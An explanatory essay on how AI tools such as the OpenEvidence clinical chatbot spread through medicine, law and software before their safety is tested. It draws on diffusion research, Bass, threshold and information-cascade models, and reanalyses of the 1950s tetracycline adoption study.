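# How AI tools spread among doctors, lawyers and engineers before their safety is tested

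## How new tools spread through a profession, and what counts as evidence for them

Doctors, lawyers and software engineers now do part of their work with AI tools, such as chatbots that answer clinical questions, programs that draft contracts and briefs, and assistants that write code. Many of them started using a tool because a colleague recommended it, because it was free, or because a rival firm already had it. The effects on patients, clients and software have usually been measured later, and for some widely used tools they have not been measured yet.

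OpenEvidence is a chatbot, free to American clinicians, that answers medical questions with citations to the research literature. By June 2026, about 700,000 clinicians were using it each month, according to a study that Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues published in *JAMA* that October. They counted users and sorted the questions but did not check whether the answers were right or whether anyone's care improved, as Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) points out. Anupam Jena, a professor of health care policy, acknowledged in Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* that there is still "limited information" on how AI is affecting patients.

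### Hybrid corn and the S-shaped curve

Sociologists call the spread of a new tool or practice through a group over time *diffusion*, and they learned much of what they know about it from Iowa farmers. Hybrid seed corn reached those farmers in 1928. It yielded about 20 percent more per acre than older varieties and withstood drought better. But its vigour lasted only one generation, so farmers who switched had to buy seed every year instead of saving it from their own best plants. In 1941 Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross, two rural sociologists at Iowa State, interviewed 259 farmers about when and how they had switched, and found that all but two had adopted the hybrid. They published the results in 1943.

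The Iowa farmers adopted hybrid corn seed slowly at first. By 1933 only 10 percent had done so, according to Rogers (1983) in *Diffusion of Innovations*, the standard textbook of the field. Three years later the figure was 40 percent, and it kept rising until nearly all of them had switched. The running total of adopters, plotted by year, forms a stretched S. Ryan and Gross reported in *Acceptance and diffusion of hybrid corn seed in two Iowa communities* that some farmers planted the seed ten years before others. Most first heard of it from a salesman, but it was usually a neighbour who persuaded them to plant it.

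The adoption curve rises slowly at first because there are few users to hear from, and flattens later because few people are left to tell. Rogers put the take-off between 10 and 25 percent adoption, and thought that beyond this range it was probably impossible to stop an innovation's spread. If that holds for AI tools, a safety study finished after a quarter of a profession has adopted a tool comes too late to stop the tool from spreading, though it may still change how people use it.

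Rogers also divided adopters into five groups by how far before or after the average date they adopted, measured in standard deviations, the usual measure of spread. People more than two standard deviations ahead of the average are the *innovators*, 2.5 percent of the total. The next 13.5 percent are *early adopters*, followed by an *early majority* and a *late majority* of 34 percent each, and the last 16 percent are *laggards*. These percentages come from the shape of a bell curve, so they are a convention rather than an empirical finding. The scheme also leaves out people who never adopt.

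The groups differ in influence. Innovators take risks, so their peers often distrust their judgment. Early adopters are the respected members of the community whom others check with before trying something, and many are *opinion leaders*, whose advice or example colleagues are especially likely to follow. The idea of opinion leaders came from a study of the 1940 American presidential campaign, in which Paul Lazarsfeld and colleagues expected to find that newspapers and radio changed votes but found very little such effect. Ideas seemed to pass from the media to opinion leaders, and from them to people who paid less attention. Elihu Katz and Lazarsfeld developed this pattern in their 1955 book *Personal Influence* as the *two-step flow*. Rogers considered it too simple, since some messages reach people directly and others pass through many people. He kept the part about persuasion, that people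 mostly learn a thing exists from the media and mostly decide whether to adopt it by talking with others.

All of this concerns *adoption*, a person's first real use of a tool, rather than *retention*, continued use after the first trial. Rogers cites a survey of Wisconsin farmers in which about as many people dropped an innovation in any given year as took it up. OpenEvidence seems to retain its users better. About 90 percent of them return from one month to the next, according to *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language article on the medical AI site iamedicale. But if every user had the same 90 percent chance of returning each month, and nobody who left came back, only 28 percent would remain after a year. Real users differ, and the committed ones probably stay much longer.

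### Why a chatbot spreads quickly

Rogers attributed most of the differences in how quickly innovations spread to five attributes, as potential users perceive them. In the studies he collected, the five together explained 49 to 87 percent of the variation in speed.

*Relative advantage* is how much better the new thing seems than what it replaces. For a doctor with a patient waiting, the chatbot often replaces a literature search she has no time to do. *Compatibility* is how well the new thing fits existing values, experience and needs. Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026) notes that OpenEvidence licenses content from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA*, which helps its compatibility. *Complexity* slows adoption, but the chatbot is simple to use because doctors can type questions in ordinary English.

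*Trialability* is the ease of trying something on a small scale. Every farmer in the corn study began by planting the new corn on part of his land. A chatbot is even easier to try, because a doctor can ask it one question without buying anything or going to a committee. Doctors often bypass the IT departments that traditionally control what software enters a hospital, according to Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026). Electronic health records, by contrast, were adopted slowly, and only really after government regulation, Jena told Harvard Medical School.

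*Observability* is how easily other people can see the results. Rogers expected innovations made mostly of information to do badly here, because there is no machine for the neighbours to look at. A chatbot largely escapes the problem, since its answer appears on a screen within seconds and a colleague can read it too. (The evidence for trialability and observability is weaker than for the other three attributes, by a review of 75 studies that Rogers cites, so they should not carry the whole explanation.)

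None of the five is a measure of safety. Relative advantage comes closest, because a safer tool is better in that respect, but Rogers meant the advantage people perceive. He wrote that it matters much less whether an innovation has a great deal of objective advantage.

A farmer who planted a trial plot of corn could see at harvest how much the seed had yielded. Yield was most of what he cared about, so his trial was also a rough test of the outcome. Doctors, lawyers and engineers can try a tool quickly and see what it produces, but still learn almost nothing about harm. A doctor who tries a chatbot sees its answer, but the effect of the treatment may show weeks later or never, and there is no identical patient who got different advice to compare. A lawyer may learn that a contract clause was bad only when the parties have a dispute, and an engineer may learn of a security flaw only when someone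 exploits it.

### A ladder of evidence

That information has to come from other kinds of evidence, which can be roughly ranked by how close the measurement comes to the people or products the work is for.

| Rung | Medicine | Law | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testimonial | A doctor tells colleagues that the tool saves her time | A partner praises its drafts | An engineer posts that it doubled his output |
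| Benchmark score | Licensing-exam questions | Bar-exam questions | Coding problems with automatic checks |
| Simulated cases | Doctors work through written cases | Lawyers write a memo for an invented client | Engineers build a practice feature |
| Trial in real work | Time, errors and changed decisions in a clinic | Time and corrections on live matters | Time and review comments on real projects |
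| Outcome evidence | Recovery, complications, deaths | What clients win, lose or pay | Failures and security flaws after release |

A testimonial shows that somebody finds the tool useful, and it can reveal a use or a failure that no researcher thought to test. But it doesn't give an error rate or compare results with and without the tool, and people who stopped using the tool seldom write one.

Companies sometimes argue that mass use is much stronger evidence than this. In a July 2026 press release, OpenEvidence (2026) announced that physicians in a Stanford-Harvard study had chosen its product over all other AI chatbots combined. "Revealed preference is the most demanding metric of a clinical tool," it wrote, because physicians "do not return to tools that fail them". This is partly right. Doctors would quickly abandon a chatbot that was often and obviously wrong, and hundreds of thousands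 of returning users are better evidence than a page of endorsements. But the argument covers only failures that doctors notice. Depending on the specialty, between 35 and 88 percent of the questions in the *JAMA* study fell outside the clinician's own field, where, according to *Nonalgorithmic*, a clinician is least able to recognise a wrong answer.

*Benchmarks* are fixed sets of questions or tasks on which AI systems are scored, so their results don't depend on users' impressions. They are cheap to run, anyone can repeat them, and they allow a fair comparison between models. In September 2026 an OpenEvidence model called Darwin became the first to score 100 percent on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of medical licensing exams, as Bruce (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*. That is good evidence that the model can handle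 exam questions with one agreed answer, but weaker evidence about other questions. According to Boing Boing, relaying NBC News, an earlier version of OpenEvidence also had a perfect licensing-exam score, but in an unpublished study it got fewer than 45 out of 100 tougher medical questions right. Newer models may do far better on the tougher questions, but they would have to be tested on them to establish that.

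A benchmark can also be sound but narrow. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) checked all 4,979 citations that OpenEvidence returned for 150 standard prompts and confirmed none as fabricated. That is reassuring, given how readily chatbots have invented references. But the researchers did not examine whether the cited papers support the answers, which a doctor relying on a citation needs to know.

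Simulated cases test the professional and the tool together, which matters because a person can make a bad decision even with a good tool. Researchers can give the same written case to doctors with and without the tool and grade their decisions against a known right answer, without putting a patient at risk. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026), a review of 45 studies, reports that AI support sometimes improved clinicians' decisions and sometimes did not. But written cases leave out interruptions, missing test results and patients who forget to mention a drug, and people tend to take more care when they know they are being graded.

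A trial in real work restores those conditions and can show whether people use the tool as its makers intended, whether it saves time, and whether it changes their decisions. There is little evidence of this kind for OpenEvidence. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a review of the literature up to January 2026, found eleven studies in real and simulated settings. In these studies, the tool often reinforced clinicians' decisions instead of changing them. A tool that leaves decisions unchanged will seldom harm or help patients.

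*Outcome evidence* directly measures what happens to patients, clients or products when people use the tool, but it is slow and expensive to get. Suppose a tool cut the rate of some complication from 2 percent of patients to 1.5 percent, a worthwhile improvement. By the usual statistical standards, a trial would need more than 20,000 patients to detect the difference reliably, and the company might replace the model before the trial ended. In *Generalist Versus Specialist*, Spichak reports a lack of independent evaluations and of real-world data on whether the AI models clinicians use improve patient outcomes.

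A study's design matters as well as the height of its rung. In a *randomised trial*, researchers assign the tool to some people or sites by chance and compare them with the rest. They can do this with simulated cases or real patients. A careful randomised trial on written cases can deserve more trust than a comparison of death rates between hospitals that bought a tool and hospitals that did not, because those that bought it may have been richer or better run to begin with.

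### Pro-innovation bias

Rogers acknowledged that diffusion research has a *pro-innovation bias*, his term for the seldom-stated assumption that everyone should adopt an innovation, adopt it faster, and neither alter nor reject it. He traced the bias partly to funding. The Iowa Agricultural Experiment Station, for example, paid for the corn study to help later farm innovations spread, according to Iowa State University's *Changing How We Understand Change*. Another cause is that rejected tools leave few records, so researchers know more about adoption than about refusal, and more about continued use than about quitting.

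Both conditions are present in research on AI tools. Three of the *JAMA* study's authors work for OpenEvidence, and the study examines a product that succeeded. That is no reason to doubt the counts, and Harvard says the study was federally funded and led by Harvard researchers. But nobody has a comparable record of the doctors who tried a chatbot, distrusted it and stopped.

Rogers describes a flaw in his own doctoral research. In 1954 he surveyed Iowa farmers about the new agricultural chemicals that university scientists recommended. One farmer had rejected all of them because, he said, they killed the earthworms and songbirds in his fields. Rogers thought this irrational and rated the farmer as traditional on his scale of innovativeness. In 1972 the US Environmental Protection Agency banned the insecticide DDT as a threat to human health, and bans on several other farm chemicals followed.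 Rogers's scale measured how readily a farmer took expert advice but did not account for the possibility that the advice was wrong.

An untested tool may still be a very good one, and the clinicians who use OpenEvidence may already be giving better care because of it. The Iowa farmers who took a neighbour's word about hybrid corn were right, and those who held out gave up a yield gain of about 20 percent each year they waited.

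## How copying colleagues speeds adoption: three models

Sociologists call it *social contagion* when one person's adoption of a tool makes a colleague more likely to adopt it. Three kinds of mathematical model are especially useful for studying it. The Bass model describes how fast copying can spread a tool, threshold models explain why a tool can spread through one group and stall in a similar one, and cascade models show how sensible people can make a mistake by copying each other. Field studies are needed to tell whether doctors, lawyers and engineers really behave this way.

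### The Bass model

Frank Bass, a marketing scholar, proposed a formula for the timing of first purchases in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969), and tested it on eleven products. Let F be the share of eventual users who have already adopted. New users then arrive at the rate

(p + qF)(1 − F)

The factor (1 − F) is the share who have not yet adopted. The number p represents influence from outside the group, such as advertising, and is constant. The number q represents imitation, which has more effect as the number of users grows.

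Commonly cited averages for past products are p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 a year. At launch there is nobody to copy, so people adopt at a rate of 3 percent a year. Once half have adopted, the rate among the rest is 0.03 + 0.38 × 0.5, or 22 percent a year. To get the share of adopters at any time t, one can use the exact solution, which Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, give in their survey of such models:

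F(t) = (1 − E) / (1 + (q/p)E), where E = e^(−(p + q)t)

After four years, E is e^(−1.64), or 0.194, so F is 0.806 / 3.457, or about 23 percent. If q is 1.5 and p is still 0.03, E falls to 0.0022 and F is about 90 percent.

| Years after launch | Adopted if q = 0.38 | Adopted if q = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 7% |
| 2 | 9% | 28% |
| 3 | 15% | 66% |
| 4 | 23% | 90% |
| 6 | 44% | 99% |

Suppose a large trial takes four years to plan, run and publish, and finds the tool harmful. By then, 77 percent of eventual users on the slower curve have not started using the tool and can still be warned, compared with 10 percent on the faster curve. Adoption reaches 25 percent, the upper limit of Rogers's point of no return, after 4.2 years on the slower curve and 1.9 years on the faster one.

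It is also hard to tell early on which curve a tool is following, because the two differ by only about three percentage points after a year. *The Bass Model*, a technical note for marketers by Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn, warns that a company can estimate p and q well only after several observations of actual sales, by which time it has already made its critical investment decisions. A hospital or regulator deciding how urgently to test a tool has the same problem.

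The value 1.5 is an illustration, and there are few estimates for AI. *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) cites a study of one American university in which AI adoption outpaced the classical benchmarks by a factor of 2.34. If that means both p and q are 2.34 times the averages above, about 77 percent would have adopted after four years. One university is weak evidence, but the figure suggests that the faster curve isn't absurd.

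The data on medicines are much better. In *Nation-scale adoption of new medicines by doctors* (2012), Dunn, Braithwaite and colleagues fitted the Bass model to Australian prescriptions of 103 drugs. The median drug took 8.2 years to come within 5 percent of its peak prescribing rate. Imitation outweighed outside influence for 84 of the drugs, and those drugs tended to spread faster. Rofecoxib, a painkiller whose maker later withdrew it for safety reasons, took only 1.75 years.

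The curves fitted the prescriptions closely, but the doctors may not have been copying each other, because anything that makes adoption speed up, such as a falling price or an improving product, can look like imitation in the data. *Product Adoption and Diffusion*, a set of textbook notes, cautions that models like Bass's tend to overestimate imitation.

The model also makes strong assumptions. Lilien and colleagues list several: everyone can come into contact with everyone else, the number of eventual users is constant, and imitation only encourages adoption. Muller and Peres, in *Innovation Diffusion*, add that social influence starts at once in the model, but in real life it often takes time to begin.

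The formula's most serious omission, for professionals who can try a tool themselves, is the results of their trials. A doctor who sees a chatbot make a bad mistake and warns her colleagues should slow its spread, but the basic model doesn't include the effect of her warning. Two tools with the same p and q follow the same curve even if one of them harms patients. The formula also counts people who adopt a tool without tracking whether they keep using it, though Langrené and colleagues describe a version that subtracts users who stop.

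### Thresholds and complex contagion

Bass treated everyone who had not yet adopted as equally open to influence. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, assumed that people differ in their *threshold*, the number or share of others who must do something before they will do it too. His main example was joining a riot, but he meant the model to cover innovations as well.

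Suppose a law firm has ten lawyers, whose thresholds for using an AI drafting tool are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The lawyer with threshold 0 starts using it unprompted. The lawyer with threshold 1 follows after seeing one user, the lawyer with threshold 2 follows after seeing two, and eventually all ten use it. If the lawyer with threshold 1 needed to see two colleagues use the tool first, adoption would stop at one user, because nobody else has a threshold of 1. The average threshold would rise only from 4.5 to 4.6. If instead the lawyer with threshold 5 needed to see six colleagues use it, adoption would stop at five users.

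In general, let G(r) be the share of people whose threshold is r or lower. If a share r(t) have adopted in one period, then in the next period

r(t + 1) = G(r(t))

and adoption stops growing when the two sides are the same from one period to the next.

The outcome can also be this sensitive without a gap in the thresholds. Granovetter also modeled 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. At most about six people join if the standard deviation is below about 12.2, but nearly everybody joins if it is slightly higher. A wider spread means more people have very low thresholds, and they can be enough to lead the rest to join.

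So it is risky to infer what people think of a tool from how many of them use it. A firm where everyone uses an AI drafting tool and a firm where almost nobody does may have nearly identical lawyers. Universal adoption in the first firm doesn't mean that all its lawyers independently judged the tool good.

Some colleagues also have more influence than others. In another of Granovetter's examples, a person with a threshold of 50 percent is in a crowd of 100 where 48 have joined. But 20 of the people are her friends, 15 of whom have joined, and she counts each friend twice. That makes the share 63 out of 120, or 52.5 percent, so she joins.

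*Complex contagion* is the related idea, developed by the sociologists Damon Centola and Michael Macy, that people adopt some things only after several of their contacts have. News can spread through a single contact. Suppose that doctors sit around a large ring, that each knows the two nearest colleagues on either side, and that each will adopt a tool only after two contacts have. If two neighbours start, the doctor next to them knows both and adopts. The next doctor along knows that doctor and one of the first two, so she adopts as well, and the tool spreads around the ring. If each doctor's four contacts were instead scattered at random across the country, few doctors would know both of the first two users, and the tool would probably not spread. A doctor can therefore learn about a chatbot from one friend at a distant hospital, but may not use it until several colleagues on her own ward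 do.

A tipping-point experiment from Centola's group also found that one person can matter a great deal. Atlas of Science's *The 25 percent tipping point for social change* reports that adding one member to a committed minority turned complete failure into success in one case, and that a minority of 22 or 23 percent could look as unsuccessful as one of 10 percent. But the experiment tested social conventions, where people gain by matching each other, whereas a doctor can use a chatbot well on her own.

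The main weakness of threshold models for AI tools is that they take the thresholds as given, though these are hard to measure in advance. If a tool is free and takes a minute to try, many people may have a threshold of zero, in which case one cautious colleague can't stop the others from adopting it. Thresholds probably matter more when using the tool is professionally risky, as when a lawyer sends a client an AI-drafted contract, because it is safer to do what several respected colleagues already do.

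### Information cascades

Neither of these models explains why a sensible person would copy others instead of relying on her own judgment. Often she does so because they may know something she doesn't. In an *information cascade*, people copy earlier choices and ignore what they themselves know. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) showed in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* that copying can be rational for each person and still leave the group with the wrong choice.

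Suppose a new tool is worse than the old way of working, but doctors don't know this and start out thinking it equally likely to be better or worse. They decide one at a time whether to adopt it. Each has a private *signal*, such as an impression from a quick look at the tool, which is right 70 percent of the time. Each can see what earlier doctors chose but not their signals.

The first doctor has only her own signal to go on. She follows it, and is wrong 30 percent of the time.

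The second doctor can work out the first one's signal from her choice. If his own signal agrees, he makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the two signals cancel and he tosses a coin. The chance that both doctors wrongly adopt the tool is 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5), or 19.5 percent. The chance that both rightly reject it is 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5), or 59.5 percent. In the other 21 percent of cases, one adopts and the other rejects.

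Suppose the third doctor sees that the first two have adopted, but her own signal is unfavourable. Her signal cancels the first doctor's. The second doctor's choice is still some evidence for the tool, because he was more likely to adopt if his signal was favourable. She therefore puts the chance that the tool is better at 57 percent, and adopts. She would also have adopted with a favourable signal, so the fourth doctor learns nothing from her choice. He is in the same position as she was, so he adopts whatever his own signal is, and so does everyone after him.

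If the first two doctors split, their choices cancel out and the third is in the same position as the first. The chance that no cascade has begun after ten doctors is 0.21 to the fifth power, or about 0.04 percent. The group eventually settles on the wrong choice with probability 0.195 / (0.195 + 0.595), or about 25 percent.

One doctor deciding alone would be wrong 30 percent of the time, so watching any number of colleagues has helped very little. If 25 doctors had instead pooled their signals and followed the majority, they would have been right about 98 percent of the time, and 101 doctors would have been wrong less than once in 10,000 tries. The doctors in the cascade did worse because they never passed on their own signals. In *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, Banerjee (1992) independently reached the same kind of result, in which people do what others do instead of using their own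 information, and the group is worse off.

Respected early adopters can make this worse. If the first person to choose is known to have a slightly more accurate signal than everyone else, the second defers to her and the cascade starts immediately, so the whole group benefits from only one person's information. Bikhchandani and colleagues also expect people to stop gathering information once a cascade starts. A hospital that sees fifty others using a tool may skip its own evaluation, without knowing that most of the fifty did the same.

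Their medical example is tonsillectomy, which surgeons performed more or less routinely on millions of children although no controlled studies had shown that it was worthwhile. In 1938, some regions of England had half the national rate and others had three times the national rate, and the only explanation anyone could find was local medical opinion. One would expect such differences if doctors in each region had followed their own early adopters, but the differences don't prove that they did.

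Professionals who can test a tool and discuss it are better placed to avoid a wrong cascade than the doctors in the model. If a more careful trial makes each private signal right 90 percent of the time, the chance of a wrong cascade falls from 25 percent to about 6 percent. Colleagues also describe their experiences, which carry more information than the fact that they adopted the tool. Banerjee and Fudenberg (2004) modeled this kind of word-of-mouth learning. Professionals' needs also differ. A tool that suits a radiologist may be useless to a family doctor, who then has less reason to copy her.

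But pooling signals brings a large gain only if the signals are independent. If a chatbot is fluent and usually right but occasionally misses a dangerous drug interaction, nearly every doctor who tries it for an afternoon will form the same good impression. Doctors who share a thousand such impressions then learn little more than they would from one.

### When new evidence arrives

Cascades are fragile because they contain little information. In the example above, a doctor who sees a million colleagues using the tool should put the chance that it is better at about 75 percent, the same as after the first two adoptions. Suppose someone publishes a small unfavourable study whose result has a 65 percent chance of being right, which makes it weaker evidence than a single doctor's signal. The chance that the tool is better falls to 62 percent. A doctor whose own signal is also unfavourable now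 puts it at 41 percent and rejects the tool, while one with a favourable signal still adopts. The doctors' choices depend on their own signals again, so later doctors can learn from those choices.

Repeated public evidence makes a group more likely to settle on the right choice, though one weak study doesn't guarantee it. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the probability that a group is in the correct cascade by the thousandth person, using signals that are right 75 percent of the time. The probability is 0.81 with no public information, 0.86 with an average of one public signal per thousand people, and 0.98 with an average of ten. A better-informed person who comes late can also break a cascade, because she has good reason to trust her own judgment over the crowd's.

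They give a possible real case from a village in New Mexico, where growers took up a hybrid corn that yielded three times as much as their old seed. Adoption rose from zero in 1945 to 60 percent in 1947, then fell to 3 percent by 1949 because the villagers had decided that the new corn tasted worse. They could discover this by eating it, but people who use an AI tool could not discover most of the harms it might do for themselves.

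Doctors may also find it harder to give up an AI tool than the villagers did to give up the corn. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models people who imitate more successful peers and whose own skills fade while they rely on AI. If expert work without AI is worth 1, a population of experts takes up AI only when AI-assisted work is worth more than 1. Once everyone relies on it, anyone who stops has to relearn the work, and others are less likely to copy them in the meantime. If skills recover at a fifth of the rate at which people reconsider their choice, working without AI spreads again only when AI-assisted work is worth less than 0.32. Even a temporary advantage, such as a period of low prices, can leave people relying on the tool after the advantage has gone. These results come from a model, and the real numbers could be very different.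 But if the mechanism is right, a late trial could convince every doctor that a tool is worse than their old way of working, and many still couldn't go straight back.

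## Do professionals copy each other? From tetracycline to coding agents

For decades, the best-known evidence that professionals copy each other came from a study of how doctors in four Illinois cities took up the antibiotic tetracycline in the mid-1950s. The sociologists James Coleman, Elihu Katz and Herbert Menzel concluded that informal conversations between colleagues had helped to spread the drug, and their book *Medical Innovation* (1966) became a standard reference on social contagion. Other researchers have since reanalysed the data and disagreed about whether the doctors influenced each other at all. Similar doubts apply to newer evidence from tens of thousands of software engineers at Microsoft.

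### Tetracycline in Illinois

The drug company Lederle launched tetracycline in November 1953. Coleman and his colleagues looked in Peoria, Bloomington, Quincy and Galesburg for the general practitioners, internists and paediatricians who would have most use for the drug. They found 148 and interviewed 126, as Burt (1987) recounts in *Social Contagion and Innovation*. They asked each doctor where he usually turned for advice about treatment, and which three or four doctors he most often discussed cases with. About half the names they collected belonged to doctors outside the group, so they interviewed 98 more to get a fuller picture of who talked to whom.

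The team dated each doctor's adoption of tetracycline from local pharmacies' prescription records rather than from the doctor's memory. They checked three days of records in roughly every month, over 16 months, and noted when each doctor's first prescription for the drug appeared. Checking only some days could make a doctor's adoption look later than it was, but never earlier. By the end, 109 of the 125 doctors they could track had prescribed the drug.

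Doctors whom many colleagues named as advisers or discussion partners adopted the drug substantially earlier than the rest. *The Strength of Weak Ties* (Granovetter, 1973) contrasts this with research that portrayed early adopters as marginal people whom their peers considered deviant. According to the summary in *Diffusion and social networks* (Perez, Ratna and colleagues, 2008), a doctor's ties to colleagues were more closely related to his adoption date than any personal trait except how much he prescribed of that class of drug. Coleman and his co-authors reasoned that a doctor who is unsure about a new drug turns to colleagues, and that such conversations often lead to a shared view of it. They found this influence mainly in the first five months.

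Burt found that the apparent early influence came from the way the original study measured it. The study compared each doctor's adoption date only with those of advisers who had already adopted. A doctor who adopted in the third month was therefore compared only with advisers who adopted in the first three months, so their dates had to be close whether or not anyone had influenced anyone. The correlation between early adopters' dates and their advisers' dates was 0.56 when Burt left out the later advisers in the same way, but 0.03 when he included them.

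### Friends or rivals

Burt thought doctors might be watching their rivals instead. He called two doctors *structurally equivalent* if they had the same relations with everyone else, for example if they took advice from the same senior physician and advised the same younger doctors. They might never speak to each other, but either could replace the other, so each had a reason not to fall behind.

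The records fitted this idea better. A doctor's adoption date followed the dates of doctors in similar positions (standardised effect 0.32) and was almost unrelated to the dates of his advisers and discussion partners (0.07). For every month that similarly placed doctors delayed, he delayed a little more than half a month.

The kind of copying matters for safety. A colleague who discusses a drug can mention a patient who reacted badly to it, but a doctor who adopts the drug because a rival did learns only that the rival uses it, much like the doctors in an information cascade.

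But Burt did not think either kind of copying was the main reason tetracycline spread. Adoption driven by copying should start slowly, but tetracycline spread quickly from the start. The doctors who adopted in the first two months were not following their advisers, since it took about six months for half of those advisers to adopt. When Burt fitted the Bass model to doctors whom no colleague had named, he could not distinguish the imitation term from zero. He concluded that many doctors simply liked the new drug.

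His account of rivalry did not settle the matter either. Perez and colleagues report that David Strang and Nancy Tuma reanalysed the data in 1993 with a method that allowed for differences between doctors and changes over time, and found that advice and discussion did contribute to the drug's spread.

### Counting the advertising

None of these analyses included Lederle's marketing. *Medical Innovation Revisited* (Van den Bulte and Lilien, 2001) reports that Lederle budgeted for 105 mailings to every US physician in the first year, about two a week. Lederle also placed 26 advertisements in *JAMA*, advertised in most of the specialty journals, and sent salesmen to doctors' offices. "We swamped them with Achromycin," one salesman recalled, using the brand name for Lederle's tetracycline.

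Doctors also had little reason to consult anyone. Tetracycline was a close chemical relative of antibiotics they already used, it cost patients the same, and it had fewer side effects. Doctors were concerned about side effects after warnings about a competing antibiotic cut its market share from 38 percent to 5 percent within four months in 1952. A doctor who prescribed tetracycline for an acute infection could soon see whether it worked.

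The omission is odd because the research had begun as a marketing project. Pfizer, another drug company, wanted to know whether to keep advertising in *JAMA*, and the sociologists turned that question into a study of how innovations spread. Their questionnaire asked about company newsletters, the form Pfizer's advertising in the journal took, but not about ordinary journal advertisements. Coleman, who analysed the data, later recalled that he never saw the four communities.

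The doctors' accounts partly support both sides. When asked where they had first heard of tetracycline, 52 percent of the doctors named a salesman and 10 percent a colleague. When asked for their last source before adopting it, only 5 percent named a salesman and 28 percent a colleague, the most common answer. The Iowa farmers gave similar answers about hybrid corn. But 38 percent of the doctors said salesmen had the most influence, and only 20 percent said colleagues did. Van den Bulte and Lilien conclude from all the answers that colleagues had some influence, but not a great deal.

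They then tested the two explanations against each other. For each month, they modelled the chance that a doctor who had not yet prescribed tetracycline would start, given how many of his contacts already had. They ran four versions of the model, two for direct contacts and two for doctors in similar positions. Without advertising in the model, contagion was statistically significant in all four. A doctor whose contacts had all adopted had two to three times the odds of starting, compared with one whose contacts had not. Then they added the number of pages that Lederle and its competitors had bought in three medical magazines, assuming the effect of each page faded by a quarter every month. Lederle's advertising predicted adoption, and contagion was no longer significant in any version.

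This seriously weakens the original conclusion, but it doesn't establish that the doctors ignored each other. The researchers had no record of which doctors the salesmen visited, so their measure of advertising was the same for every doctor in a given month. Both that measure and the number of colleagues who had adopted rose over time, which makes their effects hard to separate. The advertising measure could also pick up the effects of anything else that grew over those months. In one of the four versions, contagion still raised the odds of adoption by about 70 percent, but the estimate was so uncertain that it could easily be due to chance. Van den Bulte and Lilien also acknowledge that if advertising made doctors aware of the drug and colleagues then persuaded them, a model that doesn't separate the two steps could miss the colleagues' influence.

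### A riskier drug

*Opinion Leadership and Social Contagion in New Product Diffusion* (Iyengar, Van den Bulte and Valente, 2011) is a better test, because it studies a drug that doctors had reason to worry about and uses a record of the marketing each doctor received. The drug treated a chronic viral infection that can damage internal organs and sometimes kills. Two other drugs for it were already on the market, there was little evidence on which of the three worked best over the long term, and a doctor could not quickly tell whether a patient was benefiting. After 17 months, only 35 percent of the doctors had prescribed the new drug, compared with 87 percent for tetracycline over the same period.

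The researchers surveyed doctors in San Francisco, Los Angeles and New York, and asked which colleagues they discussed the disease with and which they referred patients to. The company that sold the drug gave the researchers its records of sales calls to each doctor. The researchers included a separate term for each month in their model, so that an event that affected all doctors at once, such as the publication of a new trial, could not be mistaken for contagion.

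Doctors were more likely to start prescribing the drug when their contacts had prescribed more of it. Ten more prescriptions by a doctor's contacts in the previous month raised the doctor's odds of starting by a little over 10 percent, while a single sales call raised them by about 45 percent. The number of contacts who had prescribed the drug, whether ever or just in the previous month, made no detectable difference. Heavy prescribers plausibly have more influence because they have more experience to pass on and their continued use suggests that they are satisfied.

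Iyengar and colleagues also identified opinion leaders in two ways, by asking doctors how influential they were and by counting how many colleagues named each one. The two measures were only loosely correlated (0.32). Doctors whom many colleagues named started prescribing early and responded to their contacts' prescribing about as much as anyone else. Doctors who considered themselves influential responded less. The effect of colleagues was clear only among the 43 percent of doctors who rated their own influence lowest.

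Of the three drug analyses, this one gives the best evidence that doctors influence each other, but the evidence isn't overwhelming. Only 65 of the 185 doctors in the analysis adopted the drug, and only one of the three measures of contagion gave a positive result. Doctors also choose whom they talk to, so those who discussed the disease with heavy prescribers may already have been more interested in new treatments. The model does adjust for their number of patients and their use of the two older drugs.

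Together, the tetracycline and antiviral results suggest that doctors depend on colleagues more when a decision seems risky. The harms of AI tools can be as slow to appear as those of a drug for a chronic disease, but asking a chatbot one question probably feels no riskier than prescribing another familiar antibiotic did. Professionals may therefore start using a tool without asking the colleagues who could have warned them.

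### Why influence is hard to prove

Colleagues often adopt a tool at about the same time, and they might do so for several reasons other than influencing each other. One is *homophily*, the tendency of similar people to be connected. Engineers who enjoy new software tend to befriend each other, and they would try a coding agent early even if they never discussed it.

Colleagues also see the same advertisements, work under the same managers and face the same deadlines. Van den Bulte and Lilien quote the sociologist Max Weber's example of people in a street who all put up their umbrellas when a shower begins, responding to the rain and not to each other.

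Even a researcher who has measured everyone's circumstances can run into what the economist Charles Manski called the *reflection problem* in 1993. If a doctor's behaviour depends on the average behaviour of her group, she is also part of that average. Suppose her use of a tool, y, depends on her own caseload x, on the average use in her hospital M, and on the average caseload there X, perhaps because busier hospitals offer more training:

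y = a + bM + cX + dx

The number b is the strength of imitation. But M is the average of y over the same doctors. Averaging both sides gives M = a + bM + (c + d)X, so M depends only on X. Substituting this back into the first equation gives

y = a/(1 − b) + [(c + bd)/(1 − b)]X + dx

A researcher can estimate the number that multiplies X, but can't work out b and c from it. When d = 1, X is multiplied by 1 both if doctors imitate each other (b = 0.5, c = 0) and if they don't (b = 0, c = 1). With a suitable value of a in each case, the two hospitals produce identical data.

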